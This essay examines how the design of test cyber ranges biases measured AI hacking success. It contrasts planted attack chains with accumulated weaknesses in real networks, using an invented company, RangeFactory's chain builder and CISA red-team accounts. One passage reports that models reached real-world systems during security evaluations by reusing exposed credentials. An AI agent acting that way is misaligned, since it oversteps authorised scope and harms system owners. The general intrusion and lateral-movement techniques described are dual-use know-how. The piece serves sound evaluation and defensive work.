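# Designed attack chains and accumulated weaknesses: how the way a test network is built biases measured AI hacking success

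## Two ways a network comes to be vulnerable

AI developers and government institutes measure how well AI models can hack by letting them attack computer networks built for the test. The model works as an agent, which means it repeatedly runs commands, reads the results and decides its next step without a human choosing each action. Many of these networks contain a designed attack chain, a sequence of weaknesses that the builder placed so that each step makes the next possible. In a working company network, weaknesses accumulate over years of unrelated decisions, through forgotten accounts, skipped updates and temporary permissions that nobody withdrew. Breaking into a company network is therefore a different task from following a designed chain, even though an agent may succeed at both.

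### Flags and ranges

The simplest hacking test is the capture-the-flag challenge (CTF). In *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*, a talk on the test networks of the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), Ghanem (2025) describes a CTF as a vulnerable server with a secret string (the flag) stored on it. The player connects to the server, exploits its weaknesses to reach the flag, and scores by submitting it. Much of the appeal is that grading takes a single text comparison.

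CTFs started as competitions and teaching exercises for people. Happe and Cito (2025), in *Benchmarking Practices in LLM-driven Offensive Security*, cite research in which people applied techniques from CTFs in real penetration tests (break-ins that a system's owner has ordered), but they doubt that CTFs fully represent such work. Of the 18 test set-ups they reviewed, 16 aimed the model at single machines.

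CTFs have also become easy. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, revisited a set of CTFs whose harder challenges people had almost never solved, even with help from 2025 chatbots. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, solved every one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total.

Testers have therefore moved towards cyber ranges, isolated networks of machines for attack or defence exercises. *Cyber Ranges*, a leaflet from the US standards agency NIST, describes them as interactive simulations of an organisation's network, systems and tools, and lists training, certification and product testing among their uses. Ghanem distinguishes them from CTFs mainly by layout. A CTF is at most a handful of containers (isolated compartments for software that share one operating system) that are all visible to each other, so a quick scan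 gives the player an idea of the whole network. In a range, firewalls separate the machines, and the agent has to explore, backtrack, and apply what it found in one part of the network to another.

A range result is a figure such as how often a model finishes a simulated attack or how many steps it completes on average. AISI's range The Last Ones, for example, simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, which AISI estimates would take a person 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that this Anthropic model was the first to finish the range, in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it completed 22 steps on average. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model finished in 6 of 10 attempts in a later round.

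### The stages of an intrusion

An intrusion usually starts with reconnaissance, in which the attacker finds out which machines exist and what runs on them. The attacker then gains a foothold, the first working access to a machine inside the network. That access is often weak, so the attacker looks for a way to gain more privileges, for instance by turning an ordinary user's account into an administrator's. With better privileges, or with passwords found during the intrusion, the attacker moves between machines until they can reach their objective, such as copying a database or disrupting a control system.

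Other lists divide an attack into different stages. The Cyber Kill Chain of the defence company Lockheed Martin, which Happe and Cito reproduce, has seven phases. Several cover getting the first malicious program in and running, and none specifically covers moving between machines. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), which presents a set of ranges for testing AI systems, adds a round of internal reconnaissance after the attacker gains a foothold. This is closer to practice, since from each new machine the attacker can see things that were invisible from the last one.

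How to read a score depends on which stages of an attack the range includes and how many the agent completes. Ranges often leave out the first stage. Ghanem says that, at the time of the talk, AISI's ranges assumed the attacker already had initial access. Agents that gain a foothold can still fail to finish the attack. *RangeFactory* (Jiang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on ranges of three linked machines. Of the runs that broke into the entry machine, between 24.5% and 47.0% failed to complete the rest of the path.

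### Attack graphs

The danger from a network's flaws depends on how they combine, so a list of flaws does not show whether an attacker can use them to advance. Jha, Sheyner and Wing make this point in *Two Formal Analyses of Attack Graphs*. Jiang and colleagues give the example of a flaw that lets an attacker read files, which is no help if the next flaw requires the ability to run commands.

An attack graph is a diagram of these combinations. Each point is a state of access, such as "can run commands on the web server", and each arrow is a step from one state to another. Jha and colleagues write the graph as a set of states *S*, a set of possible steps *τ* ⊆ *S* × *S*, a set of starting states *S*₀ and a set of success states *S*ₛ. An attack is any chain of steps that begins in *S*₀ and ends in *S*ₛ.

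Marlow Instruments is an invented company with six machines and a database of customer records that an attacker wants to read. The table shows two versions of its network: the built network, which a range builder has prepared for a test, and the working network, where the same six machines have been through eight years of ordinary business.

| Machine | Built network | Working network |
|---|---|---|
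| Web server, open to the internet | Old software with a published flaw; a settings file with a file-server password | Current software; a contractor's forgotten test page, still on its factory password; leftover permission to read the file server |
| File server | A script with the backup server's password | A guest log-in, open to the internet since one client project; a spreadsheet of office PC log-ins; a print service with a real flaw that yields only the print queue |
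| Office PC | Nothing of use | A saved log-in for the backup server |
| Backup server | A key to the database server | A full copy of the customer records; an account that also administers the domain controller, because the backup software would not install otherwise |
| Domain controller, which checks everyone's passwords | Nothing of use | No flaw of its own |
| Database server, with the customer records | Accepts the key | Accepts anyone whom the domain controller approves; a retired reporting tool's log-in that opens an empty table |

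The attack graph of the built network is a single line from the internet through the web server, file server and backup server to the database server. This is a planted route, which the builder put there on purpose and knows to work. The office PC and the domain controller are background systems, included to make the network look like a company's. Removing any one of the four steps keeps the records safe.

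In the working network the graph branches. The attacker can reach the file server directly through the guest log-in, or by way of the test page on the web server. From there the spreadsheet opens the office PC, and the PC's saved log-in opens the backup server. The attacker can then read the copy of the records on the spot, or use the backup account to take over the domain controller and, through it, the database server. Two ways in and two ways out make four routes. Removing the test page closes only two of them, whereas deleting the spreadsheet closes all four. (Jha and colleagues study this problem in general: finding the smallest set of security measures that makes a network safe.)

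Routes multiply quickly as networks grow. SpecterOps (2026), a security company, writes that a large organisation may have billions of attack paths. This is a vendor's figure, but it is less surprising than it sounds, because ten steps with eight alternatives each give more than a billion routes. Most of those would share nearly all their steps with thousands of others, so the number of routes is a poor guide to how easy a network is to break into.

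The working network also contains dead ends, which are real weaknesses or plausible leads that bring the attacker no closer to the records. The print service and the reporting tool's log-in are two examples. Formal attack graphs leave out dead ends by design. Jha and colleagues require a graph to contain only states that lie on some successful attack, which suits a defender who wants to know what to fix. An agent inside the network has no such graph and may spend hours on the print service before it opens the spreadsheet.

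### What success on the built network implies

The range overstates an agent's ability if the agent succeeds in reading the customer records more often in the built network than in the working network, given the same starting place, objective, and budget of time and money. It understates that ability if the agent succeeds less often in the built network.

The answer matters because people act on range results. *Path to Astra* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that OpenAI rates its models' hacking ability from evaluations. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AISI has said its latest range results support the "Critical" rating of two of those models. Such ratings raise false alarms if ranges overstate what agents can do on working networks, and lead to late warnings if ranges understate it.

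### Planted, cluttered, defended

People often call ranges "unrealistic" to explain how they differ from working networks, but the word covers at least three separate properties: whether someone planted a route, whether the network is cluttered with old systems, excess permissions and dead ends, and whether it is well defended. A typical range has a planted route, little clutter and weak defences, while a typical working network has no planted route, a lot of clutter, and defences that vary from one machine to the next. Because all three properties differ, a simple comparison of the two can't show which one affected the result.

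Each can vary while the others stay put. A tester could fill Marlow's built network with abandoned accounts and leave the planted route as it is. Jiang and colleagues do something close to this: they place each of 287 attack chains in four networks whose background systems differ in number and kind. (They also note that a route known to work does not rule out others, so even a planted network may have ways through that its builder never intended.)

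Defence can also vary independently. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) reports that attacking agents succeeded 41–100% of the time on ranges with no active defenders, and 0–55% of the time once AI defenders were added. "Defended" can refer to strict controls or to active monitoring, and a network can have strict controls with nobody watching the alarms. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes such a range, with no planted attack route, which two OpenAI models solved in every completed run. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, adds that the range had no legacy clutter and no people or AI responding to incidents.

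Keeping the three apart also clarifies what some familiar caveats cover. AISI wrote that The Last Ones and its sister range were easier targets than real environments because they lacked defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for setting off alerts. Those reasons all concern defence, and they leave open whether the planted route also made the range easier.

### Overstated, understated, or narrower

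Designed ranges may overstate ability because the builder guarantees that a route exists and that most of what the agent finds belongs to it. Ghanem remarks that CTFs seldom contain substantial red herrings, and that many training ranges do little to confuse the player about what to do next, whereas an attacker in a corporate network may chain together several weaknesses and still get nowhere. The Next Web's *A cheap piece of software erased Booz Allen’s own AI threat ranking* reports test results that support this argument. Every model the consultancy tried scored near the ceiling on a planted flaw, while all nine frontier models scored zero on a genuine, unseen flaw in a large production library. These results are weaker evidence about networks, because an intruder often needs only to find something like Marlow's spreadsheet, which is a different job from finding an unknown flaw in mature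 software.

An attacker on a working network may take any route that works, and years of neglect leave many of them. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reports that models from four companies reached real-world systems during security evaluations in the summer of 2026, mostly by basic means such as reusing exposed credentials. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has seen a marked rise in AI-assisted attacks since September and says that none of the weaknesses involved are new (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). These cases are all successes. Without a count of the networks where an agent tried and failed, they show that working networks can be easy to attack but give no success rate to compare with a test range's.

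A more modest position is that range scores are a narrow measurement but still useful. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* calls its cyber tasks narrow and still uses them to track a trend. In November 2025 AISI estimated that the length of task a model could complete was doubling every 8 months, and by February 2026 it had shortened the estimate to 4.7 months. Scores may be wrong about how well models would do on working networks and still show the right direction of change. This requires the gap between performance on built and working networks to stay about the same from one model to the next. If newer models have mainly become better at following clues left by the builder, the trend is biased too.

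## How a designed attack chain is built backward from its solution

The clues that an agent follows through a range are there because of the order in which the builder worked. An intruder starts at the edge of a network and finds out where it leads. A range builder starts from the objective and adds whatever an intruder will need to reach it. For the built network of Marlow Instruments, the work might go like this:

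1. The builder chooses the objective, the customer records on the database server.
2. The builder decides what access it takes to read them. A log-in is enough, so the builder makes the database server accept a key.
3. The intruder has to be able to get that key, so the builder stores it on the backup server.
4. The same reasoning repeats one machine further out, and then again. The backup server's password goes into a script on the file server, and the file server's password into a settings file on the web server. The web server faces the internet, so its weakness can't depend on anything inside the network. The builder installs old software with a published flaw.
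5. A password is useless to someone who doesn't know what it opens. The builder therefore leaves linking information, such as the backup server's address in the same script.
6. The builder attacks the finished network from the internet to check that the whole chain works.

As a result, every password on the route opens something, and the intruder reaches each stage with what it requires. An agent can benefit from this without knowing that the network is a test. Trying each new password on the next machine is a good habit on any network, but on a designed chain it works every time. In Marlow's working network, the same habit also leads to the retired reporting tool's empty table.

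The builder knows the solution before the test begins. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), OpenAI's account of two openly released models, describes five range scenarios. In one version of the test, testers give the model a rough plan for reaching the goal, which they can do only because they know the route. In the Online Retailer scenario, the hard parts are finding the web server's flaw and then realising that the best next move is to use credentials for Azure, Microsoft's cloud service. *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* describes an exercise on a conventional range as "a puzzle with a fixed solution", although it mainly criticises the lack of anyone defending the network.

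Designing chains by hand is slow. Tung, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *AEGIS*, report that two attack paths for a three-day exercise of the Singapore Armed Forces took up to 30 person-months of expert work. With their own system, a person still chooses the goal, and the software then looks for routes to it through an existing exercise network. It tries each exploit separately, from a machine in the same part of the network as that exploit's target, and then searches for a sequence that works from the outside.

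### What builders put in and clear away

Hack The Box and OffSec run training platforms where outside contributors build machines for others to break into. Their instructions to contributors are a good guide to how a careful builder works.

Hack The Box advises contributors to list their goals before they start work on the machine, then find a single story that connects the goals and guides the player from one part to the next. The platform's rules for contributors, *Machine Submission Process* (Fischer), require a coherent path and prohibit unreasonable guessing. *New Machine Submission Process* (b3rt0ll0, 2021) allowed no dead ends on medium machines, which typically took about three steps, and no pointless ones on hard machines. Only builders of machines in the hardest category could add dead ends freely, preferably for a purpose.

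In one of Hack The Box's examples, a builder worries that a password in a configuration file is too easy to find and moves it into an encrypted backup. Unless the story is about backups, the extra step feels as if it was added to waste time. The builder should therefore leave it out, though nobody edits a company's network this way.

OffSec's *User Generated Content FAQ* also requires builders to delete old log files and wipe every user's command history. With rare exceptions, they may use Docker, a common program for running containers, only if breaking out of a container is part of the attack chain. A working machine has old logs, command histories and containers for reasons unrelated to intruders. Most of this is useless to an attacker, but command histories sometimes contain passwords. Removing this material therefore makes the planted route easier to find, and can also remove a route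 that nobody planned.

Some of the rules make high scores harder to get. Hack The Box discourages contributors from leaving passwords in the comments of a web page, because administrators rarely do so. It also asks that the machine's fictional owner have a reason to run every vulnerable component. OffSec now requires almost all new labs to be "AI-resistant", meaning they should make an AI model's attempt longer and more expensive without becoming harder for people. A low AI score on such a lab partly reflects this added length and cost.

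These habits suit teaching, and they have spread to AI testing because training is probably the largest market for ranges. Ghanem says many training ranges artificially limit the possible actions because each range is built to demonstrate or test a particular vulnerability. CTFs leave out long reconnaissance because players find it boring, but Ghanem thinks testers could learn a lot from it about how models differ from people.

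Ghanem also criticizes programs that assemble ranges automatically from a stock of attack steps. They tend to lose the coherent story in which, for instance, a suspicious-looking PDF on one machine reveals the layout of another part of the network. Ghanem would like both more story and more red herrings. Adding only the story makes the range easier, because every document that connects two machines on the route also points towards the objective. A real company's files constantly mention other machines too, but most of those mentions have nothing to do with the customer records.

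### RangeFactory's capability atoms

Jiang and colleagues from Peking University, Huawei and Southeast University built RangeFactory, a system that automates the construction of attack chains, and documented each stage of the process. The system draws on 257 small vulnerable environments, each containing one known flaw listed in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities.

RangeFactory first attacks each flaw to find out what it lets an attacker do. One agent exploits the flaw, and an independent check confirms that the exploit worked. A second agent then takes over the foothold and tests what it allows. For example, it may make the compromised machine contact a chosen address to see whether an attacker could reach other machines from there.

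The result is a "capability atom", a record that contains the vulnerable environment, what the exploit requires, what it grants, and instructions for carrying it out. The requirements include the service that contains the flaw and any privileges the attacker must already have. The grants come from a fixed list of six: running commands, reading files, writing files, reaching the networks attached to the machine, obtaining a credential, and logging in with one. A grant counts only if a probe has confirmed it, even if an agent has inferred it. RangeFactory turned 239 of the 257 environments into atoms; the other 18 failed because of missing files or unstable behaviour.

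The next step is a template for the network. In the published experiment, it has three layers (for example, a public-facing zone, an application network and a data network), with one empty slot for a vulnerable machine in each layer and a final objective in the last. RangeFactory then works forward, filling the slots from the outermost layer inward. The design is still backward in that the objective and the number of steps are set before RangeFactory picks any vulnerabilities.

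To fill a slot *s*, the system keeps an account Σ of everything the attacker holds so far: footholds, confirmed capabilities, credentials and reachable services. It may place an atom *a* in the slot only if

Σ ⊨ *P*(*a*, *s*),

where *P*(*a*, *s*) stands for what the exploit requires in that position, and the symbol ⊨ means that Σ satisfies it. The system then adds the atom's grants to Σ and moves on to the next slot. If nothing fits, it goes back and tries a different atom earlier in the chain.

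Suppose the first flaw only lets an attacker read files, and the service in the second layer accepts connections only from inside the network. The system rejects this pair because reading files doesn't give the attacker a position on that network. It would accept a first flaw that lets the attacker run commands. Under RangeFactory's rules, command execution also gives access to whatever files and networks the template permits, but it doesn't automatically give the attacker any passwords.

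RangeFactory also checks practical conditions that it recorded during the first attacks. For instance, some exploits need the victim's machine to connect back to the attacker, so they fail if a firewall blocks that connection.

Jiang and colleagues report that the system went through 23,789 proposals, some only partly filled, and rejected 92.3% before building anything. That left 1,840 candidates, made up of 460 chains each placed in four networks.

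In the last stage, end-to-end validation, RangeFactory builds each candidate range and an agent attacks it from the entry point to the final objective. The agent runs on DeepSeek-V4-Pro and has up to 300 turns and one hour. It has instructions for every exploit, because the purpose is to test the network rather than the agent. If an attempt fails, another agent diagnoses the problem and may allow a retry. The system accepted 1,148 ranges, built from 287 distinct chains.

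### How rarely flaws fit together by chance

Jiang and colleagues also measured how much the matching contributes by comparing four ways of combining vulnerabilities. Each had the same atoms and templates, 200 proposals, and the same validation budget.

| Basis for combining vulnerabilities | Network ran properly | Agent completed the whole chain |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 88.5% | 4.0% |
| Published descriptions of the flaws and services | 91.0% | 13.5% |
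| What each exploit grants and requires | 94.0% | 43.5% |
| Grants, requirements and known practical conditions | 95.0% | 60.0% |

Almost all the networks ran, so the differences in the last column come mainly from whether the flaws fit together. Each flaw was exploitable on its own, yet a random set formed a working chain only 8 times in 200. The biggest improvement, 30 percentage points, came from knowing what each exploit actually grants. Even with full matching, 70 networks ran properly but had no chain the agent could complete. The builder therefore has to work to create the orderly progression that an agent meets in a finished range.

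It would be a mistake to read the 4.0% as the chance that a working network has a route through it. These networks have one vulnerable machine per layer, so there is one intended chain, and a single misfit breaks it. With three vulnerable machines in each of three layers there would be 27 possible chains. If each had an independent 4% chance of working, at least one would work in about two networks out of three. (The chains would share machines and so would tend to fail together, which makes the true figure lower.)

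The experiment also leaves out much of what makes Marlow's working network vulnerable. Jiang and colleagues used published software flaws, in containers, in straight chains of three, so their set of atoms would not include a forgotten spreadsheet of log-ins. They say they do not cover Windows domains, cloud permissions or branching attack graphs.

The percentages also depend on the validator, because a chain counts as failed if DeepSeek-V4-Pro doesn't complete it with the instructions and budget it was given. When Jiang and colleagues gave 150 rejected candidates from the main construction run to another model, Kimi-K3, it completed 12 of them.

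### Only beaten networks survive

During validation, RangeFactory keeps only the networks that an agent has already broken through. As a side effect, agents tested later never face the networks where the validating agent got stuck.

This selection effect changes what a success rate means. If an agent completes half of the accepted ranges and the rejected candidates really were unsolvable, it would complete only about 31% of the 1,840 candidates that passed the matching stage. Jiang and colleagues describe their scores as conditional on the validated set and do not assume that the set is unbiased.

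The filter also favours routes that use quick, reliable exploits, because an exploit that works one time in ten or takes an afternoon is less likely to be validated within an hour. Happe and Cito point out that real exploits are often unreliable. They give the example of EternalBlue, a Windows exploit that has a low chance of success and can crash the target. An attacker who crashes a machine may lose that part of the route.

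RangeFactory records combinations that failed and avoids them later, so it becomes more selective over time. In a later batch, 21 of 24 known conflicts came back without those records, compared with 8 when the records were used. This is sensible engineering, but it makes the surviving chains even cleaner.

The ranges may favour the model that validated them. Jiang and colleagues found that DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored below two other models when it attacked the accepted ranges without instructions, and they conclude that it had no trivial advantage. This is some evidence that the selection didn't bias the ranking of the models, but it doesn't settle whether the selection raised all the scores. A chain that one language model can complete with instructions may be easier than average for other language models too. Kimi-K3 failed on 138 of the 150 rejected candidates, which could mean that those networks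 had no working chain or that Kimi-K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro get stuck in the same places.

Hand-built ranges go through a similar filter. OffSec requires contributors to supply a script that breaks into the lab automatically, and a walkthrough with screenshots as proof that it works. Hack The Box staff test each machine against its author's written solution. *Automated Generation of Cybersecurity Exercise Scenarios* (Skandylas and Asplund, 2026) describes a generator that places locks and keys much as a video game does, and includes solvability among the properties a scenario generator should have.

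### Why builders want a known route

An agent's failure is hard to interpret if the network has no known attack route, because the agent may be weak or the network may be secure. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* recommends a reference solution for every task, which proves that the task is solvable and that the grading works. It adds that when a frontier model fails every one of many attempts, the cause is usually a broken task rather than an incapable model. That rule is reasonable for most software tasks, but on a well-defended network, even a capable model may fail every attempt because the network is secure.

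Known solutions also make grading easy and scores comparable. Hack The Box ran ten models on ten challenges, ten times each, for *Benchmarking LLMs for cybersecurity* (2026). All the models had the same tools and prompt. An attempt counted only if the agent submitted the right flag, so a program could grade all 1,000 runs without anyone reading them.

A tester who knows the steps can also award partial credit, which is how AISI can report an average number of steps completed on The Last Ones. Happe and Cito warn that partial credit assumes progress is linear. They also warn that if a list of correct steps names a particular tool and the model uses its newer replacement, the grader may miss a step that succeeded. They recommend defining each step by its result.

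*Cyber Ranges for AI*, a SpecterOps datasheet, advertises test scenarios with defined boundaries and known completion paths. The company, which helped design and build the ranges behind AISI's research on multi-step attacks, takes the scenarios from its own work breaking into clients' networks and calls them its "greatest hits". The agent may use any method, and customers can compare its results with human completion rates. SpecterOps argues that this approach combines realistic compromises with "the rigor of structured assessment".

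This is sales material, but the approach does answer the common objection that planted routes are contrived. The steps are not contrived if the same techniques worked against real companies. The rest of the client's network is harder to reproduce. The consultants first had to find the route among everything else they could have tried, and a collection of successful attacks leaves out the attempts that failed.

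A similar problem affects scenarios based on real incidents. Irregular, a company that tests AI models, bases its private benchmark *CyScenarioBench* on an analysis of past attacks. It turns the attackers' decisions into a tree of steps with preconditions, then builds a new environment around the tree. At its most demanding level the benchmark has several possible paths, and its environments include legacy systems and simulated employees whom the model can try to deceive. These features bring it closer to a working network than a single chain would. But well-documented attacks are mostly ones that at least partly succeeded, so the scenarios are drawn from a sample biased toward success. Irregular accepts that some artificiality is unavoidable.

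### What researchers had tested on by 2025

Research on AI hacking has only recently begun to use multi-machine ranges. Happe and Cito's review covers 19 papers up to May 2025 and 18 testbeds, all but two of which consisted of single-machine targets. Seven of the testbeds were new benchmarks that reused existing CTF cases, ten were newly created, and one combined two earlier benchmarks. All the papers reported whether the model succeeded, but only six tracked its intermediate steps.

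Happe and Cito trace the preference for small, clean tests to researchers' desire for reproducible results. A test with a single weakness on a single machine is more likely to give stable results across runs than a network in which an early accident changes everything that follows. But such tests can't show whether a model can plan an attack across several machines.

In Happe's own research, this preference removed routes. An early study used lin.security, a practice machine with several weaknesses side by side. The models kept taking the same simple paths, so the other weaknesses went largely untested. Happe and colleagues later gave each class of weakness its own virtual machine. This was a sensible way to test which weaknesses a model can exploit, but the models could no longer choose between them.

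One of the two network testbeds, GOAD ("Game of Active Directory"), had the opposite problem. It is a practice network for Active Directory, the Microsoft system that manages accounts and permissions in many companies. Happe and Cito describe it as having five Windows servers, 30 users and dozens of potential attack paths, many of them interdependent, with no authoritative list of them all. Researchers could count the machines and accounts that a model took over, but they couldn't tell what share of the weaknesses the model had found. GOAD's creators planted its weaknesses deliberately, but its users still had no complete map of the ways through it, which is one of the main difficulties of a working network.

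## How weaknesses accumulate in working networks and what routes they leave

Marlow Instruments' working network gives intruders four routes to the customer records, though nobody planned them. Each flaw began as a reasonable solution to somebody's problem, and the routes exist because the flaws happened to connect. Dunagan, Zheng and Simon (2009), in *Heat-ray*, blamed complexity, saying that security settings had multiplied faster than the tools for managing them. Tools that map attack paths have since become standard, but Ngo (2026), in *Practical Graph Optimisation and AI-Driven Models for Active Directory Security Hardening*, still describes networks that drift from good practice in daily operation through administrators' mistakes and careless log-ins. Vannier, Besnard and Boisset (2024), in *AD Miner*, remark that the weaknesses have often "survived decades of bad practices".

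### How the weaknesses get there

When a project ends, nobody has a reason to withdraw the permissions it needed. Marlow's contractor wanted the test page to display a few documents, so an administrator gave the web server read access to the file server. Removing that access later might break something and draw a complaint, while leaving it in place causes no problem that anyone notices.

Even a deliberate clean-up can leave attackers a way in. In August 2026 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) reported that its red team, which attacks organisations by agreement to test their defences, had broken into two organisations. *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs* (Paganini, 2026) recounts that at one of them, a water utility, a disabled account still owned an application that could read and send every employee's email. The red team re-enabled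 the account and gained access to every mailbox.

Reusing a password can open many routes at once. If Marlow had ten office PCs and a technician gave them all the same administrator password, an intruder who extracted it from any one PC could log in to the other nine. The shared password would add 90 arrows to the attack graph, nine from each PC.

Administrators usually give permissions to groups of users, and a group can belong to another group, which makes permissions hard to follow. Suppose Marlow puts its whole helpdesk group inside the server maintenance group for a weekend migration, and the server maintenance group already belongs to a group that manages backups. A helpdesk trainee can now alter the backups, even though nobody approved that access and each membership looks harmless by itself.

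Exceptions build up in firewall rules in the same way. A client of Marlow's once had to upload large drawings, so an administrator opened the file server's guest log-in to the internet. The client finished years ago, but the rule remains. Anyone reviewing it would have to find out whether somebody still depends on it, and the person who knew may have left.

A merger connects two networks, each with its own accumulated weaknesses. If Marlow bought a rival, staff would want to share files from the first week, so the administrators would make each network accept the other's log-ins. Every neglected account at the rival would then be a possible way into Marlow, and no one would know both networks well. Partnerships create similar links. CISA (2024) describes an assessment of a US federal agency in which the red team used the agency's trust relationships to move into a partner organisation.

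Forgotten test systems keep their factory settings because nobody thinks of them as being in use. Marlow's test page still has its original password. In CISA's 2026 report, the red team got into the second organisation, a government services body, through a web application with default passwords on several built-in accounts. Forgotten systems also make the defenders' work harder. IntelFusions' *One SOC caught CISA's red team in 2 minutes. One never did* (2026) reports that defenders at the same organisation received an alert about a server whose owner and purpose they couldn't identify, and dismissed it as a false alarm.

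Some routes last no longer than a working day. When an administrator logs in to an ordinary PC, their credentials may stay in its memory, where an intruder on that PC can steal them. The intruder can then use the stolen credentials to reach other machines and collect the accounts logged in there, a chain that Dunagan and colleagues call an identity snowball. Marlow's saved log-in for the backup server is a more permanent route, which exists because an employee wanted to check the backups without walking to the server room.

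### The shape of the routes

Many of these weaknesses matter only in combination. The spreadsheet on Marlow's file server is useless to an intruder who can't get into the server, and the guest log-in helps only if there is something like the spreadsheet to find. At the government services body, the network by default let any ordinary user register up to ten computers, and its certificate service let users request certificates in somebody else's name. According to IntelFusions, the red team registered a computer, obtained certificates for privileged accounts, and gained control of the whole Windows domain.

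Researchers have measured the structure of a few real networks. In *The epidemiology of lateral movement*, Powell (2019) mapped a Windows network of 3,389 systems, after merging near-identical machines. On the map, an arrow ran from one system to another if a local administrator's account on the first could also administer the second. Powell then worked out how far an intruder could get by repeatedly stealing credentials from one machine and using them to log in to the next.

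Most starting points led to hardly any other systems. There were 889 systems with no arrows in either direction, and the average system led, directly or through others, to fewer than three more. But 56 systems were unusually good places to start. Two of these each led to 80 others, one because it had direct access to 73 systems and the other mainly through chains of up to five steps. Powell points out that the problem in the second case was the whole sequence, since no single account had an alarming amount of access.

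When Powell added a week of administrators' log-ins to the map, the number of arrows rose from 8,747 to 547,334, and the average system led to 373 others. But the new arrows all started from the 362 systems, about a tenth of the network, where an administrator's credentials were available. Only 35 of roughly 2,000 local administrator accounts could reach any of those log-ins. An intruder who took over a random workstation by email had about a 4% chance of landing one step from an administrator of the entire domain.

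Powell also found seven bottlenecks, systems that lay on an unusually large share of the shortest routes to a top administrator's log-in. Defenders could watch those seven instead of the roughly 230 systems that had some route.

Powell warns that these numbers come from one network and can't be generalized to others. They also exclude software flaws and depend on the assumption that an intruder can always steal the credentials on a machine. Even an isolated machine may hold the data the intruder wants. Still, the map suggests that an agent on such a network could reach very little from most starting points but almost everything from a few.

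*ADSynth* (Nguyen, Falkner and Nguyen, 2024) compared artificial networks with a university's Active Directory, a graph of about 100,000 points and 1.2 million arrows. In the university's network, about 0.02% of ordinary users, or roughly six of some 30,000, had a route to the Domain Admins, the accounts that control everything.

The few routes also converged on the same points. In the artificial network that most resembled the university's, some points each lay on more than 80% of the shortest routes to the Domain Admins. In networks from two older generators, which hand out permissions at random, the busiest points lay on only 20–40%. Nguyen and colleagues also ran a tool that removes the most useful links one by one until all the shortest routes are gone. It had to remove about 600 links from a network made by one of the older generators, but only 29 from the more realistic one, with a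 similar result for the university's own network.

A working network has unplanned routes, but it isn't random. A company connects people and machines that need to work together, and an intruder can use the same connections. When Jiang and colleagues combined flaws at random, only 4.0% of the networks had a chain their agent could complete. Groups help explain the bottlenecks. If a company gives 50 people access to 200 machines through one group, 10,000 person-machine pairs depend on that group's permission. An intruder can use any of these pairs until an administrator removes the permission, which closes them all at once.

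Severe neglect may remove a network's choke points. When Nguyen and colleagues increased the number of mistakes in their generator, routes multiplied and no significant choke point remained. The generator scatters mistakes at random, so this result may not hold for a real company whose mistakes cluster around a few overworked administrators.

Estimates of the share of users with any route differ enormously. Ngo cites a survey in which about 70% of users had at least one path to the most critical accounts and systems. That figure appears to come from a vendor, and it includes paths to targets other than Domain Admins. These two factors don't seem enough to explain the gap between 70% and 0.02%, so working networks probably vary a great deal, and a test range with one typical layout can't represent them all.

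Practice networks seldom have either shape. According to SpecterOps' *LudusHound* (2025), most labs have something like one domain and a couple of workstations, and rarely reproduce nested groups, excess permissions or logged-in users. SpecterOps had reason to stress the problem because it was introducing a tool to fix it, but a lab of that size cannot include hundreds of systems that give an attacker no route further in.

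### An intrusion with its wrong turns

Red-team reports describe the route an intruder actually took through a network, whereas maps of permissions show only the possible routes. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience*, published in late 2024, recounts a roughly three-month operation against an unnamed critical infrastructure organisation. The team started without inside knowledge of the network.

| Attempt | Outcome | What happened |
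|---|---|---|
| Malicious emails to 13 employees | Failed | One person ran the attached programs, but a security control that the team didn't know about stopped them. The team turned to machines that faced the internet. |
| An old, unpatched service on a web server | Worked | The team found a web shell, a small program that runs commands for whoever connects to it, already on the server. |
| Excess rights of the web server's account | Worked | The team took full control of the server, and with it gained access to a file share used by hundreds of people. |
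| Keys from the file share | Worked, then partly lost | The team collected 61 private keys, spread through the Linux servers, and reached six sensitive systems through a management server. Defenders later noticed. |
| A certificate file from the same share | Worked | It opened a server that could capture other machines' log-ins. The team used this to take over the Windows domain, about two weeks after entry. |
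| Administrators' portable workstations | Reached, but led nowhere | The team hoped that somebody would carry an infected machine into a closed network. It waited several weeks, and no machine called back from one. |
| The network of industrial control devices | Failed | The team entered three neighbouring networks and a database fed by the devices, but found no path to the devices themselves. |
| Workstations of the people who run the devices | Partly worked | The team opened a monitoring dashboard with a password from a user's files. It found no way to take over the devices, and time was short. |

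Several attempts to deal with the outdated software on the web server left this route into the network open, and one of them probably made it easier to use. The security staff had warned managers about the software, and the managers had accepted the risk. The staff then set up a programme for outsiders to report flaws, and a participant broke in through the outdated software. The defenders thought the web shell was probably left over from that programme. They had also installed a web firewall as a safeguard, but had set it to record attacks without blocking them.

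Linux file shares normally prevent an administrator of one machine from reading everybody's files. The organisation had switched that protection off on this one for a few legacy systems, so an intruder who controlled one web server could read the home folders of hundreds of users.

Individually, most of these steps would fit into a designed attack chain. A range builder might plant excess rights on a web server, keys on a shared drive or an unprotected certificate. The network also contained the kind of linking information that builders add, since the team guessed from the certificate's file name which server it belonged to. Employees need clues like that to do their work.

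Marlow's built network holds one password for each step, whereas this file share yielded 61 keys and the team had to find out what they opened. The team also had a certificate for a server with a setting that let it capture log-ins. There were 42 servers with that setting, and any of them could have given an intruder more power over the domain. The Linux and Windows routes separated after the file share, but both began there, which made it a bottleneck. When defenders cut the team back to four machines, it lost time but could carry on, whereas an intruder on a single planted route would have had to start again or give up.

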